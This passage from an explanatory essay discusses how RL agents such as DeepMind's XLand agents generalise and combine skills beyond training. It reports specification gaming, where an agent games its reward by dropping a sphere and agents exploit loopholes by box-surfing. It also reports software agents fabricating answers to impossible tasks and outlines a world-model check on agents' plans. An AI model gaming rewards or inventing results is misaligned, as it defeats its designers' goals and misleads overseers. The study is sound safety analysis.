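If someone had relied on the ledge to keep the agent away from the pyramid, the agent would have gotten past it with a loose slab and a freeze gadget. Lifting an object and freezing it are harmless on their own. An agent with 10 skills can perform 10,000 sequences of four, counting repeats. Most are useless, but a developer who tests the 10 skills one at a time learns little about the sequences.

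The world-model theorem gives another reason to think an agent's abilities may extend beyond its training tasks. The proof requires only a small set of simple goals, and an accurate model learned from them would in principle be enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. The agent would still have to plan with the model, and the theorem doesn't show that it does.

Specification gaming, in which an agent earns the reward its designers specified without doing what they wanted, adds to the problem. In the rolling-sphere task, Stooke and colleagues' fourth-generation agent earned reward by lifting the sphere and letting it drop. The reward rule itself had a loophole, unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal.

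Agents often find loopholes by combining ordinary actions, as the seekers did when they surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek. If such a trick appears during training, designers can notice it and change the rules. The ramp is more worrying because the agents may have first combined those actions after training ended.

Language-model agents also carry assumptions into new tasks. For example, Lv and colleagues' software agents made up answers to impossible tasks. Language-model agents can combine their software tools in far more ways than a tester can check one by one.

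Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could lead to a safeguard. If a capable agent's policy contains a world model, people could extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans. One version of the result requires the agent to be competent only by the standards of its own beliefs, and the method then recovers those beliefs, even where they are wrong. In principle, this could reveal, before an agent falls into a pit, that it expects every pit to have an exit. The researchers leave methods that work at a realistic scale to future research.

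### How people interpreted XLand

XLand divided opinion when DeepMind announced it in 2021. Some readers in online discussions called it a large step towards general AI. They compared it with GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, and expected bigger versions with more training to improve steadily. One commenter argued that moving things around until something works is harder than it sounds, because the agent has to choose the right objects, try this only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as it succeeds.

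Others thought the agents were competent only within one narrow simulator. They pointed out that the laws of physics never changed, that every goal had the same simple logical form, and that recognising a solution is easier than planning one. One sceptic predicted that the agents would fail in any environment that wasn't very similar to XLand. On this view, an agent can cope with a new value of some feature, such as the colour of the goal object, only if that feature varied a lot in training.

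The CoinRun result supports the sceptics' emphasis on variety. So does the chasm result, because training never varied whether a pit had an exit. The ramp result is harder for sceptics to explain, because training also never varied whether the goal object started within reach. They could reply that the slab, ledge and slope were all familiar and only their arrangement was new.

Later results favour a more cautious view. Larger networks and more tasks raised the Adaptive Agent's scores on generated tasks, as the optimists expected, but the agent still failed the task that required using one object to push two others together. Stooke and colleagues report no test of the 2021 agents in another simulator, so it is unknown whether the agents' skills would carry over. So far, the evidence supports only transfer to new arrangements of familiar objects under familiar physics.

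DeepMind named the lack of varied training tasks as a main limit on how general such agents can become. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, suggest studying generalisation with scaling laws, formulas that would relate the complexity of an agent's problems to its ability to generalise. They argue that reinforcement learning needs its own laws because the complexity of the problem can vary, which they see as a key difference from language modelling.

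A law of this kind could predict average scores on new tasks, but it would be less reliable for the ramp and the chasm if it measured complexity only by world size or the number of steps in a solution. Two worlds could match on both measures and still differ in whether the agent gets a second try.
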